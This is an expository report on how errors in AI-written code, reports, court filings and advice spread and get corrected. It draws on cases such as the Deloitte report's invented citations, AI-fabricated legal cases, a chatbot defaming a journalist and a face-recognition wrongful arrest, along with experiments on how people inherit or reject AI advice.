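| Each line counts once | 0.90 | 0.43–1.89 |
| Each pull request counts once | 1.19 | 0.91–1.55 |
| Each block of adjacent lines counts once | 1.56 | 1.07–2.28 |
| Each line counts once, without the largest Devin request | 1.42 | 0.87–2.34 |
| Each line counts once, with bundled and generated files | 0.39 | 0.15–1.04 |
| Each line counts once, compared only within the same project | 1.06 | 0.41–2.08 |

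A single pull request accounts for much of the difference between the first rows. It added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme, and people later changed only 4.8% of them. Those lines were 41.7% of all the Devin lines in the data. Devin's five largest requests contained half of its lines, and people changed 5.5% of those, compared with 37.5% of the lines in its other 407 requests. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but counting lines mostly describes a few huge contributions, while counting requests describes the typical one. Liu and colleagues' survival rate has the same problem, because it counts every issue equally and commits with at least one issue had an average of 17.5.

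Bundled files distort the comparison in the other direction. Projects often store copies of other people's code or files generated by a program, and replace the whole file at each update. In this dataset, 96% of the lines in such files came from human pull requests, and most of those lines were in one file. During the study, 46.5% of human lines changed when these files were included, compared with 25.0% when they were excluded. Including them makes agents' code look more durable by comparison, because routine file replacements are counted as changes to human code.

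Treating each line of code as independent can make a result look more certain than it is, because lines in one project often change together. For example, one commit restyled 128 lines that Devin had written, and counting these as 128 independent events greatly exaggerates the evidence. When Rahman and colleagues treated lines as independent, they found in 15 of 22 analyses across projects that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, they found this in only 3, no more than they would expect by chance. When they compared code only within the same project, they found no significant difference in any of 22 analyses. But only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, so these comparisons could reliably detect only a difference of about threefold or more.

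Results were more consistent for supervised tools, whose code appeared to last longer than human code in nearly every analysis. The difference was significant in about half of them. Most of this result comes from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same 53 projects. Code may last because it is good, but it may also last because nobody uses it or has noticed its faults.

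This evidence doesn't show whether people correct AI code sooner, because most changes are not corrections. After allowing for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the commits that changed code fixed a defect, for both agent-written and human-written code. Many studies identify fixes from keywords in the commit message, which can mislead. For example, the commit that restyled Devin's 128 lines had a message beginning with "fix:", although it changed only the code's appearance. When Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis of defect fixes on their own data, agents' code received fewer fixes than human code when the labels were based mainly on keywords (hazard ratio 0.68), and more when AI models assigned the labels (1.37). Neither difference was statistically significant.

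The evidence is clearer on who changes agents' code. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that changed it, or 83.7% when they counted every commit that named an AI co-author as an agent's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report that the agent that wrote the code makes most follow-up fixes, but they counted only verified fixes, whereas Rahman and colleagues counted every kind of change. The agent Devin usually returned to its own code within days, often to continue the same task.

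### What a lack of follow-up fixes can show

He and colleagues looked for signs that thinner review had let more defects through at the company that set out to double its output. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. They also found no clear sign of excess follow-up fixes. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was about as likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code as a new feature there.

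The test is coarse, because He and colleagues could not see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change. It also leaves out fixes by other people and defects that surface after two weeks. Less reassuringly, they found that AI adoption at the level the company had reached by April 2026 was associated with 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The data do not show whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or new ones.

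A more basic difficulty is that people fix only the defects they notice. If a share b of changes contains a defect, and people notice and fix a share d of those defects within two weeks, then a share b·d of changes gets a follow-up fix. Suppose 10% of human-written changes contain a defect and people fix 60% of these in time, which produces 6 fixes per 100 changes. If 15% of AI-written changes contain a defect but people fix only 40% of these in time, the fix rate is the same, yet 9 defects remain per 100 AI-written changes, compared with 4 per 100 human-written changes. These numbers are invented, but a company whose reviewers read less of the code has particular reason to worry that d is low.

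*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people in popular Python projects. The agents' requests were about as likely to introduce bugs as the people's, or less likely, and most of the differences were not significant. But researchers usually identify the commit that introduced a bug by tracing back from its fix, which misses bugs nobody has fixed. The study also draws on AIDev, the same public collection of agents' pull requests used by Duma and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues, so the three studies do not provide independent samples of AI-written software.

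### Applications that nobody reviewed

The projects in these studies have maintainers, and most had at least 100 stars, but many AI-written applications have only an owner who cannot read the code. Lovable, which builds and publishes web applications from a chat, has many such customers. In spring 2025, two employees of its competitor Replit scanned 1,645 applications built with Lovable and found 170 that exposed users' data to outsiders. These applications relied on database rules to control who could read each record, but the rules were missing or too weak.

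The Register reported in February 2026 that a researcher, Taimur Khan, had found an application built with Lovable whose access check blocked logged-in users and admitted people who had not logged in. The application exposed the data of more than 18,000 people.

No step between writing these applications and publishing them stopped the errors. Lovable introduced a security scan in April 2025, but according to Matt Palmer, one of the two Replit employees, it checked whether access rules existed, not whether they worked. An owner who tests an application with missing rules sees the right data, because owners are supposed to have access. Opening the application as a stranger, or from a second account, would expose the fault. Adding the right rule may take minutes, but it does not retrieve any data that outsiders have already copied.

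## Correcting documents and decisions already in use

Documents create the same problem as leaked data, because people may copy them before anyone corrects the original. When the transport office changes its briefing from 12% growth to 2%, the finance department's budget and the newspaper's article still contain the old figure.

An error spreads without extra effort, since people copy it along with everything else. A correction spreads only if each person who passed on the error also passes on the correction. If the chance of that is g at each step, the correction reaches a document k steps from the original with probability

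gᵏ.

If g is 80%, the correction reaches 80% of the documents that drew directly on the original, 64% of those two steps away and 51% of those three steps away. The office can write to everyone who received the briefing, but it rarely knows who took the figure from the budget or the newspaper.

### Why people go on using retracted information

People who receive a correction may still reason from the error, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In the usual experiment, participants read a series of statements about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests that somebody stored flammable liquids carelessly, and a later one retracts this. Participants then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and the retracted claim typically still influences their answers. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based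 measures*, this can happen even when people remember the correction, or when researchers have warned them that false information tends to persist.

Corrections usually reduce people's reliance on false information, though often not to the level of people who never saw it (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022, *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*). One explanation for the remaining reliance is that people build a mental model of the event and do not fully update it after a retraction. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports evidence for this account from an experiment with 435 people. On this view, a budget officer may remember that growth was really 2% and still think of the buses as crowded.

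In one experiment, Connor Desai and Reimers compared corrections that blamed a mistake on either deception or honest error with corrections that gave no reason, and found no evidence that the explanations helped. Telling readers that an AI invented a figure may therefore do little to stop them using it.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes two experiments, with a total of 1,223 people, that tested warnings and corrections for a misleading AI-generated article. The article influenced readers' reasoning whether they believed a person or an AI had written it. Discrediting AI as a source beforehand lowered readers' general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. A disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading had no effect either. Correcting the article's content afterwards worked better.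 A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" is therefore a poor substitute for telling readers which claim was false. The article was deliberately misleading, so the effect may differ for people who have already built their own work on an AI's accidental error.

### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that enforces jobseekers' obligations. The final report contained references to works that did not exist. It took three months to get from the flawed report to a published correction:

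| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Date of Deloitte's final report, which the department published that month |
| 22 August | A journalist asks the department about four suspect references |
| 2 September | Deloitte tells the Department of Finance that AI tools caused errors |
| 8 September | The employment department asks for its final payment back |
| 26 September | Deloitte sends corrected versions |
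| 3 October | The corrected report appears online |
| 14 October | Deloitte's chief executive apologises |

Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, told Fortune (2025) that he had alerted the media. He knew the field well enough to find the references suspicious. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released the journalist's enquiry, which listed two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. She had confirmed that neither existed. One was cited on five pages. Readers of a footnote rarely have such good evidence, because only the supposed author knows for certain what she has written.

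In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained that its staff had used AI tools at the end of the project to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. They had checked the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The journalist's enquiry listed four mistakes, and a further review then found more.

An argument may still lack support after a false reference is replaced. The journalist had also pointed out that the report gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney, and questioned whether the real article supported the passage that cited it. Deloitte corrected the references, revised the court summary and edited the text for clarity, then confirmed that these changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. Its chief risk officer had directed the review, which Deloitte called independent.

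Deloitte's account of the errors also needed correcting. Deloitte stated in its letter that the employment department knew what had caused them. The department's deputy secretary replied that nobody had told her staff about the role of AI, and asked Deloitte to correct the statement in writing. Deloitte also said in its letter that the AI output had been reviewed in line with policy. Six weeks later, in its apology, it accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

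The department asked Deloitte to return A$97,587.11, the last instalment of the fee, and Fortune reported in October that the firm would pay a partial refund. A refund compensates the client but doesn't help people who used the July version, who would have needed a list of the changes. Deloitte sent the department copies with every revision marked, but the email was headed "Not for distribution".

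### Invented cases in court filings

Courts leave an unusually good public record of AI-introduced errors, because judges often describe them in their decisions. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in cases where AI produced invented citations or other false material. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from about 712 eleven months earlier (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

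The number of new cases appears to be falling:

| Period in 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| January–March | 462 |
| April–June | 435 |
| July–September | 376 |
| October to 23 November | 117 |

Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, but some of it may come from delays in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, although the database held only about 712 when that year began. If the figures go by the date of each case, more than 200 older cases must have entered the database late, and the counts for the latest quarters may grow in the same way. The database also can't include invented citations that no court noticed.

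In the best-documented incidents, the opposing side usually found the errors. Opponents have a strong reason to look up each citation, and a case that does not exist is easier to expose than a weak argument. But people do not always correct an error properly once it is pointed out. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who, on learning that he had cited an invented precedent, promised not to do it again and then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

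### When a judge's own order contains the error

Judges sometimes ask one side to draft an order for them to sign. An invented case cited in a lawyer's brief can then be copied into the draft and end up in a ruling with legal force. In 2025, two judges also issued faulty orders after their own staff used AI. The table shows how courts dealt with four such rulings.

| Ruling | Who raised the errors | Time until a court withdrew or vacated it | What followed |
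|---|---|---|---|
| *Shahid v. Esaam*, Georgia | The losing party, on appeal | At most 21 months | A new hearing |
| *Payne v. State*, Georgia | The appeal court questioned the prosecutor | Nearly 8 months | A new order |
| Judge Neals, New Jersey | The defendant's lawyer | 23 days | A corrected opinion, 27 days later |
| Judge Wingate, Mississippi | The defendants | 3 days | A corrected order the same day |

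In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a woman tried to reopen a divorce that a court had granted in her absence. She argued that her husband had not looked for her properly before giving notice by publication. The trial court refused. Its order relied on two nonexistent cases, and the husband's lawyer appeared to have written it. The appeal court suspected that AI was involved but made no finding about how the cases got into the order (Watkins, 2025).

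The wife had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one an appeal court normally presumes that the trial court followed the law. She overcame that presumption by pointing out that both cited cases were fictitious. The husband's lawyer did not respond to this point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The appeal court fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum, and ordered a new hearing. It did not decide whether the divorce should stand, so that question was still open almost three years after the decree.

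In *Payne v. State*, Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence for murder, asked for a new trial, and the trial court refused in an order drafted largely by a prosecutor. Georgia's Supreme Court asked the prosecutor whether the false citations in the order had been in her draft, and she replied that she did not believe so. According to the court's decision, reproduced in FindLaw's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, the prosecutor later admitted using AI to prepare both the draft order and her briefs without checking the citations.

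The court had listed nine suspect citations. The prosecutor identified twelve more in her earlier briefs, and the court then found at least one that she had missed. It suspended her from practising before it for six months and required a new order that neither side's lawyers had drafted. Payne was still waiting for a valid answer to her request. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Georgia's Court of Appeals found an invented case in another order that a party's lawyers had drafted.

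The two federal judges could repair their orders faster because the cases were still before them. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals had refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. In a letter to the courts' administrators, Neals (2025) explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against his rules, and that his chambers had released an early draft by mistake. The opinion cited real cases but got some of their outcomes wrong, so checking that each case existed would not have caught these errors. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* lists three that judges had dismissed, although the opinion said they had not.

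Neals wrote that the quick withdrawal avoided irreparable harm to the parties and their lawyers. But shareholders suing a different company had already cited the opinion in support of their case. A letter reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) identifies that company as Outlook Therapeutics. After the company's lawyers pointed out some of the errors, the shareholders told Bloomberg Law that they would withdraw the citation. The correction thus reached the second court because the company's lawyers had a reason to check the opinion. Law360's *In re CorMedix Inc. Securities Litigation* dates the corrected opinion to 19 August, 50 days after the original.

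Judge Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocked a Mississippi law on diversity programmes in public schools. Wingate (2025) explains that a law clerk used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that his chambers, too, published a draft before the usual review. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the errors in the two judges' orders included a misquoted state law, references to people who had no part in the case and false quotations attributed to defendants.

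Both judges removed the faulty versions from public view because they did not want anyone to cite them. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported that Senator Chuck Grassley asked them to restore the originals so that the public could see what the courts had done. Wingate declined, although a copy remained attached to a motion in the case. Neals's corrected opinion has a footnote about the withdrawn draft. Removing a faulty order keeps new readers from relying on it, but someone who has already relied on it needs to compare the two versions. A court could meet both needs by keeping the original available with a prominent notice on every page.

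### Corrections in the press

Newspapers often depend on chance or on the person quoted to catch a false quotation, because they have no opposing lawyer to check it. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) lists known cases. The New York Times attributed a quotation to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was actually an AI's summary of his views. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column by an invented author, and became suspicious only when the supposed author sent an invoice in another name. Wired had also accepted work from a fake freelance journalist before paperwork exposed the fraud.

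Publishers often respond by removing the article. The Australian site Crikey took down a series because its writer had used ChatGPT against the site's rules, and the Sydney Morning Herald removed an academic's article for a similar reason. One Guardian page in Tobitt's collection has only a notice that the paper removed the article "for editorial reasons". Removal stops new readers from seeing a false statement, but earlier readers can't tell from such a notice which statement was false, or whether any was. The research on continued influence suggests they need a specific correction.

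A printed book is harder still to correct. Scientific American reports that *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on public discussion, contained more than half a dozen quotations that its author acknowledged were invented or misattributed. The publisher can correct an electronic edition, but not the printed copies readers already have.

Like the court database, these cases leave out errors that nobody caught. They also don't provide a typical correction time.

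### Retracted papers that stay in use

Scientific journals have a formal procedure for retracting papers, but it is slow. D'souza (2026), in *The Long Tail of AI Errors*, gives a median of 550 days from publication to retraction for 764 papers. This figure is weak evidence about errors introduced by AI, because D'souza writes for a company that sells citation checks and does not name the analysis behind the figure. D'souza also describes the papers both as "AI-related" and as flagged for AI problems, so the count may include research about AI that AI had not corrupted.

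Better data exist on what happens after retraction, though they cover papers withdrawn for all sorts of reasons. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) took a random sample of 400 retracted papers and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, a public index of research. Of those 397, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. OpenAlex marked 392 of the 397 as retracted, so information about the retractions was available.

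Some of these late citations may be harmless. A paper can take more than a year to publish, so its author may have written it before the retraction. Other authors may cite a retracted paper to criticise it. Gracia's attempt to measure how authors used the retracted papers failed its own quality check. In the 24 citations that it did confirm, none of the authors mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the results. Half of the sampled papers had at most one late citation, while one paper had 637 of the 2,210.

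### How old errors return through AI

Uncorrected copies can also end up in the data used to train AI models. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for this purpose, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, 79% of them without any mention of the retraction. The same study checked a collection of European Union laws against the EU's official corrections. Of the 2,082 errors it could test, 1,989 remained uncorrected. For example, the collection's French copy of one directive required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, but the corrected text requires two.

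Five AI models answered 59 questions about passages that the EU had corrected. They often gave neither version, but of the 127 answers that did give one, 57 (45%) gave the uncorrected version. Even a careful person can miss the error, because anyone who checks the answer against the law as first published will find the same error there and conclude that the AI was right.

When the models saw the original and corrected versions of a passage side by side without labels, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. When each version had a date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose the corrected one 99% to 100% of the time. The labels more or less gave away the answer, which is the purpose of a correction notice, but a notice works only if it stays with the text.

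Gracia co-founded a company that develops tools in this field, several of the study's quality checks failed, and a single AI model made most of the judgements. The study found no evidence that the models had learned the errors from these collections. Humans made the errors, but the mechanism does not depend on who made them.

AI-written articles can also repeat a false claim without endorsing it. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) describes a simulation in which four AI models wrote news articles about twelve facts over five rounds, using a mix of accurate and inaccurate sources. From the third round, the models in one version also read the previous round's articles, while those in the other read more outside material. By the last round, reading earlier AI articles had raised the share of articles containing the complete false claim by 7.3 percentage points, but had lowered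 the share that endorsed it by 8.3 points.

An article can pass on a false claim without endorsing it, by reporting it as something others have said. If a journalist's AI tool writes that "estimates of bus growth range from 2% to 12%", the next writer can still pick up the wrong figure. Liu also tried removing the false details from the earlier articles, but this made little difference in the main test, where the outside sources still supplied them. Those sources favoured the false version by three to one, so the simulation shows how an error can persist after a partial clean-up but doesn't measure how often this happens.

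### False claims about a person

Wang and colleagues note that in ordinary conversation, people prefer to let the speaker who made a mistake correct it. But when an AI makes a false claim about someone, the person harmed usually has to discover the error and prove it.

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had reported on criminal trials for years, asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot about himself in 2024. It described him as the perpetrator of crimes like those he had covered, including child abuse. Prosecutors declined to act because no human author had made the claims. After a data protection authority contacted Microsoft, the claims disappeared, but they returned three days later.

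In the chatbot case, unlike that of the Deloitte report, there was no document to correct. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so blocking one answer may not remove its cause. The likely cause here was a set of accurate articles with Bernklau's name on them, which he had no reason to retract. To show that a repair had lasted, he would have had to keep asking about himself in different words indefinitely. He also could not send a correction to other people who had asked about him, because their chats were private.

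The evidence is less discouraging for people who do receive a correction. *Did he or didn't he?* describes three experiments in which people read 27 statements about a man named John, including a damaging one that the researchers later retracted for some participants. The retracted claim still influenced their impression of him in one experiment, but they fully discounted it in the other two. The participants had no history with John and had made no decisions about him, unlike an employer who has already rejected an applicant.

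### A wrongful arrest

An AI's mistake about a person can do lasting harm once officials act on it. Police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft that another man had committed, after face-recognition software suggested him as a possible match. The case took more than five years from the theft to a settlement:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | A man steals watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit |
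| March 2019 | A search using a still from the security video produces Williams's old driving licence photo |
| July 2019 | A security contractor picks Williams from a set of six photos |
| 9 January 2020 | Police arrest Williams outside his home and hold him for about 30 hours |
| 23 January 2020 | Prosecutors drop the case but keep the right to charge him again |
| June 2020 | After the New York Times reports the case, the prosecutor's office says he can have his record cleared |
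| June 2024 | The city agrees to pay him $300,000 and to restrict police use of face recognition |

Before the arrest, the police had the contractor choose from six photos, but this added little independent evidence. The contractor had seen the theft only on the same video the software had used. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in that video, so he was likely to stand out among the six photos even if he was innocent. Treating the contractor's choice as confirmation counted the resemblance twice, as the radiologists did with evidence from a single X-ray.

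During questioning, Williams held the picture of the thief beside his own face to show the officers that they were different people, but they did not release him until that evening. He also had an alibi, a video he had posted from his car on his way home from work at around the time of the theft. The New York Times reported that the police had not asked for an alibi before arresting him. By then, more than a year had passed since the theft, and someone without such a record might have been unable to say where they had been.

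After the charge was dropped, Williams still had an arrest record and the police still had his fingerprints. Five months later, the prosecutor's office offered to have them removed. Under the settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face-recognition match or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. The city also agreed to review earlier cases in which officers had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant.

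## Why people and organisations often fail to learn from AI mistakes

Detroit changed its rules on face recognition only after a wrongful arrest, a news report and a settlement. Most organisations would rather learn from an AI's mistakes earlier, by watching how its advice turns out. Few people in the experiments on catch rates could learn this way, because they rarely found out whether they had been right. But even physicians who saw the outcome of every decision did not learn that an AI had misled them.

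### How acting on a false label seems to confirm it

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to imagine treating a rare disease with a new drug. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because, in both groups, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones.

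The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the "less sensitive" ones. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. On average, they rated it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

The recoveries themselves can make such labels look right. Suppose a physician treats 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 15 of the 30 others. The expected results are:

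| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|
| Treated patients | 24 | 15 |
| Recoveries among them | 16.8 (70%) | 10.5 (70%) |
| Untreated patients | 6 | 15 |
| Recoveries among them | 1.2 (20%) | 3 (20%) |
| All recoveries | 18 (60%) | 13.5 (45%) |

More of the "highly sensitive" patients recover, as the AI seemed to predict, but only because the physician treated more of them. If *t* is the share of a group that the physician treats, the share that recovers is

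0.7t + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.2 + 0.5t.

In this formula, the label matters only through its effect on *t*. To expose the error, the physician has to compare treated with untreated patients within each group. The difference is 50 points in both groups, so the drug works equally well whatever the label.

One physician's results are also noisy. With these numbers of patients, chance would produce a gap of more than 15 points between the treated patients in the two groups about a third of the time. But such gaps are equally likely in either direction, so chance cannot explain why physicians on average rated the drug higher for the "highly sensitive" group.

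The physicians also treated so many patients that they had few untreated ones for comparison, only about 3 in the "highly sensitive" group and about 13 in the other. Their average rating was nearly right in the larger of these comparisons, which suggests that they judged well when they had enough untreated patients, but a second experiment counts against that explanation.

In that experiment, 118 other physicians tested a drug that did nothing. The recovery rate was 70% with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0. The physicians treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the "less sensitive" ones, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. Each physician had an average of about 19 untreated patients in the "less sensitive" group, yet they still did not see that the drug was useless. The overall recovery rate could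 not have misled them, because it was the same in both groups. They may instead have counted the patients who recovered after treatment, about 16 in the "highly sensitive" group and 8 in the "less sensitive" group. Physicians who treated more patients in a group also tended to rate the drug higher for that group.

The physicians could not use their medical knowledge, because Vinas and colleagues had invented the disease and the drug. They also did not know whether anyone had tested the AI. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* accepts that following the labels may have been reasonable in those circumstances. That is a better defence of the treatment decisions than of the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing all 60 results.

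The same thing can happen in a transport office. Suppose an AI marks some bus routes as promising, and the office runs extra buses on them. Passenger numbers rise on those routes, perhaps only because there are more buses. To test the AI's judgement, the office could add buses to a few unmarked routes chosen at random and leave a few marked ones unchanged. If the AI is right, this puts some of the extra buses on less promising routes, so the test suits decisions in which either choice is acceptable.

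### Errors that outlast the AI

People can also learn an AI's mistakes and keep making them without it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had people sort images of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each image. Its suggestions were always wrong for one kind of sample, which had 40% of one colour and 60% of the other, and right for the rest. After 60 images, participants sorted 25 more without the AI.

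Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, later tested whether a warning would help. Some participants read that AI systems can be biased and make wrong recommendations, while others read only that such systems can reduce human error. The table gives people's error rates on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong, in the main experiment from each paper:

| Group | First phase | Second phase, with no AI |
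|---|---|---|
| 2023, AI in the first phase | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| 2026, AI in the first phase, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 2026, AI in the first phase, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| 2026, no AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

The task was easy without help, so the AI caused most of these errors, and many of them continued after the AI was removed. Participants in the 2023 experiment also tended to apply the AI's mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which it had never advised them.

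Learning the task alone first did not protect people from the AI's errors. In another of the 2023 experiments, one group worked without the AI and then with it, and their error rate on the critical samples rose from 7% to 37%. A second group started with the AI, and their error rate went from 37% to 33% when the AI was switched off, which was not a statistically significant fall. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may need time to start paying attention again, or may have learned the AI's faulty rule.

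The evidence for warnings is mixed. In the 2026 experiment shown in the table, the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than the unassisted group after the AI was switched off, but the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the inherited bias. However, comparing the warned and unwarned groups with each other is a more direct test, and they did not differ significantly. The warning also had little effect while the AI was on.

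A separate experiment with 198 people gives stronger support. Warned participants made errors on about 17% of the critical samples with the AI and 14% afterwards, compared with about 30% and 28% for unwarned participants. A third experiment divided 175 students into three groups. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and the last read nothing about its accuracy. Their error rates with the AI were 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively. Only the first and last groups differed significantly, and only in the second half of the phase with the AI, so the experiment does not show that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct".

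People may know how often an AI fails without knowing when it will fail. In the 2026 experiment in the table, most participants who used the AI noticed errors, and they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still followed it on about a third of the samples it got wrong. A warning that named the kind of sample the AI gets wrong would presumably have helped more, but an organisation can give such a warning only if it already knows where the AI fails.

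The effect extends beyond tissue samples. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who worked repeatedly with biased AI systems became more biased themselves across a range of tasks.

### When checking might build skill

An AI that makes no mistakes can also weaken people's judgement by giving them no chance to practise. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which some high-school students used a chatbot freely while practising mathematics. They scored lower on a later exam, taken without the chatbot, than students who had practised without one. A chatbot that gave only hints did little of this harm.

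Trattner proposes that people learn to judge claims mainly from the checks they make themselves. Suppose an advertisement claims that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, and the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. An AI correctly replies that the evidence is insufficient. Someone asked only for a verdict can copy this answer. But if they are asked what change to the trial would alter the verdict, they have to work out that the trial studied the wrong people.

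In the theory, people check more when they doubt the AI. Their estimate of its reliability starts from what they have been told and changes as they see its answers turn out right or wrong:

estimated reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n).

Here ρ₀ is the reliability people were told, *n* is the number of answers they have seen, *m* is the number that were right, and κ is the number of answers that the stated reliability counts for. If people hear that the AI is right 80% of the time, κ is 10 and the next 24 answers are all right, their estimate rises from 80% to 94%. A warning therefore has less effect on people's estimates when no errors follow it.

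Each check strengthens the person's memory of the rule, such as asking whether a trial studied the right people. Reading the explanation without checking adds much less. Memories fade, but more slowly if the checks are spread over time. Trattner simulated 24 practice claims over three weekly sessions, with a test 90 days later in which people had no AI:

| Practice | Claims checked | Gain in later accuracy |
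|---|---|---|
| The AI is always right, and people know it | 16% | Baseline |
| The AI is always right, but people hear that it sometimes errs | 40% | 2.4 points |
| The AI sometimes errs, and people know it | 57% | 3.6 points |
| The AI is always right, but the task requires a check | 100% | 5.8 points |

These numbers follow from the model's assumptions, and Trattner has not yet tested the theory on people. Its riskiest assumption is that people learn equally well from a check whatever prompted it. If so, doubting the AI should bring no further benefit once the task requires a check. On a rival view, doubt also makes people think harder during each check. But even if doubt doubled what they learned, the simulated difference would be only about 0.9 points, which a real experiment might not detect.

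The theory also assumes that a reliable source explains the right answer after every claim. Workplaces rarely provide such explanations, though they could in training. For example, the transport office could ask new reviewers which year a practice briefing uses for comparison, rather than whether the briefing looks correct, and then explain why the year matters.

### Rejecting good advice after an error

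Seeing an AI fail can also put people off advice that is better than their own judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, people used application data to predict how well business students had done, and a statistical model using the same data was more accurate. Participants first saw the results of 15 predictions by the model, 15 of their own, both sets or neither. They then chose whether to use the model's predictions or their own to earn a bonus on ten new cases, at $1 for each close prediction.

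Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. Across their studies, people who had seen the algorithm's results were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform a person.

That reaction can lead to more errors. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the person using it would be wrong in 15%. Giving up the AI would triple the number of errors. If the AI had been right in 95 of the last 100 cases, one more error should lower the estimate of its accuracy only to about 94%. An error deserves more weight if its cause will recur. For example, if an assistant regularly picks the wrong year for comparisons, the manager should distrust its comparisons but can still use it to tidy up the text.

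In one of Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiments, by contrast, 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, yet many continued to rely on it. They could accept or reject each suggestion, whereas the people predicting students' results had to choose one source for all ten cases. Those people had also seen the true result after each prediction. Either difference might explain why they rejected the model, but neither set of experiments tested this.

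*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. This control may keep them from abandoning a good tool, but it does not ensure that they modify the answers that are wrong.

Conversation may change how people learn whom to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that earlier experiments restricted advice to simple formats such as yes-or-no cues. A long conversation reveals more about an adviser's competence, but it also lets the adviser use rhetoric and emotional language. Trust could therefore become more or less accurate.

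### What a correction changes

Even when a person learns the right lesson, the AI and the rest of the organisation may not change. A correction typed into a chat normally affects only that chat, unless the product saves it for later use. If the transport manager corrects the year in one briefing, a colleague can get the same mistake the next morning. To prevent this, someone has to change more than the briefing:

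| What changes | Who can change it | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One briefing | The manager | Further use of that wrong figure | The next briefing repeats the error |
| The office's standing instructions | Whoever maintains them | The same error by colleagues who use them | The model ignores or loses the instruction |
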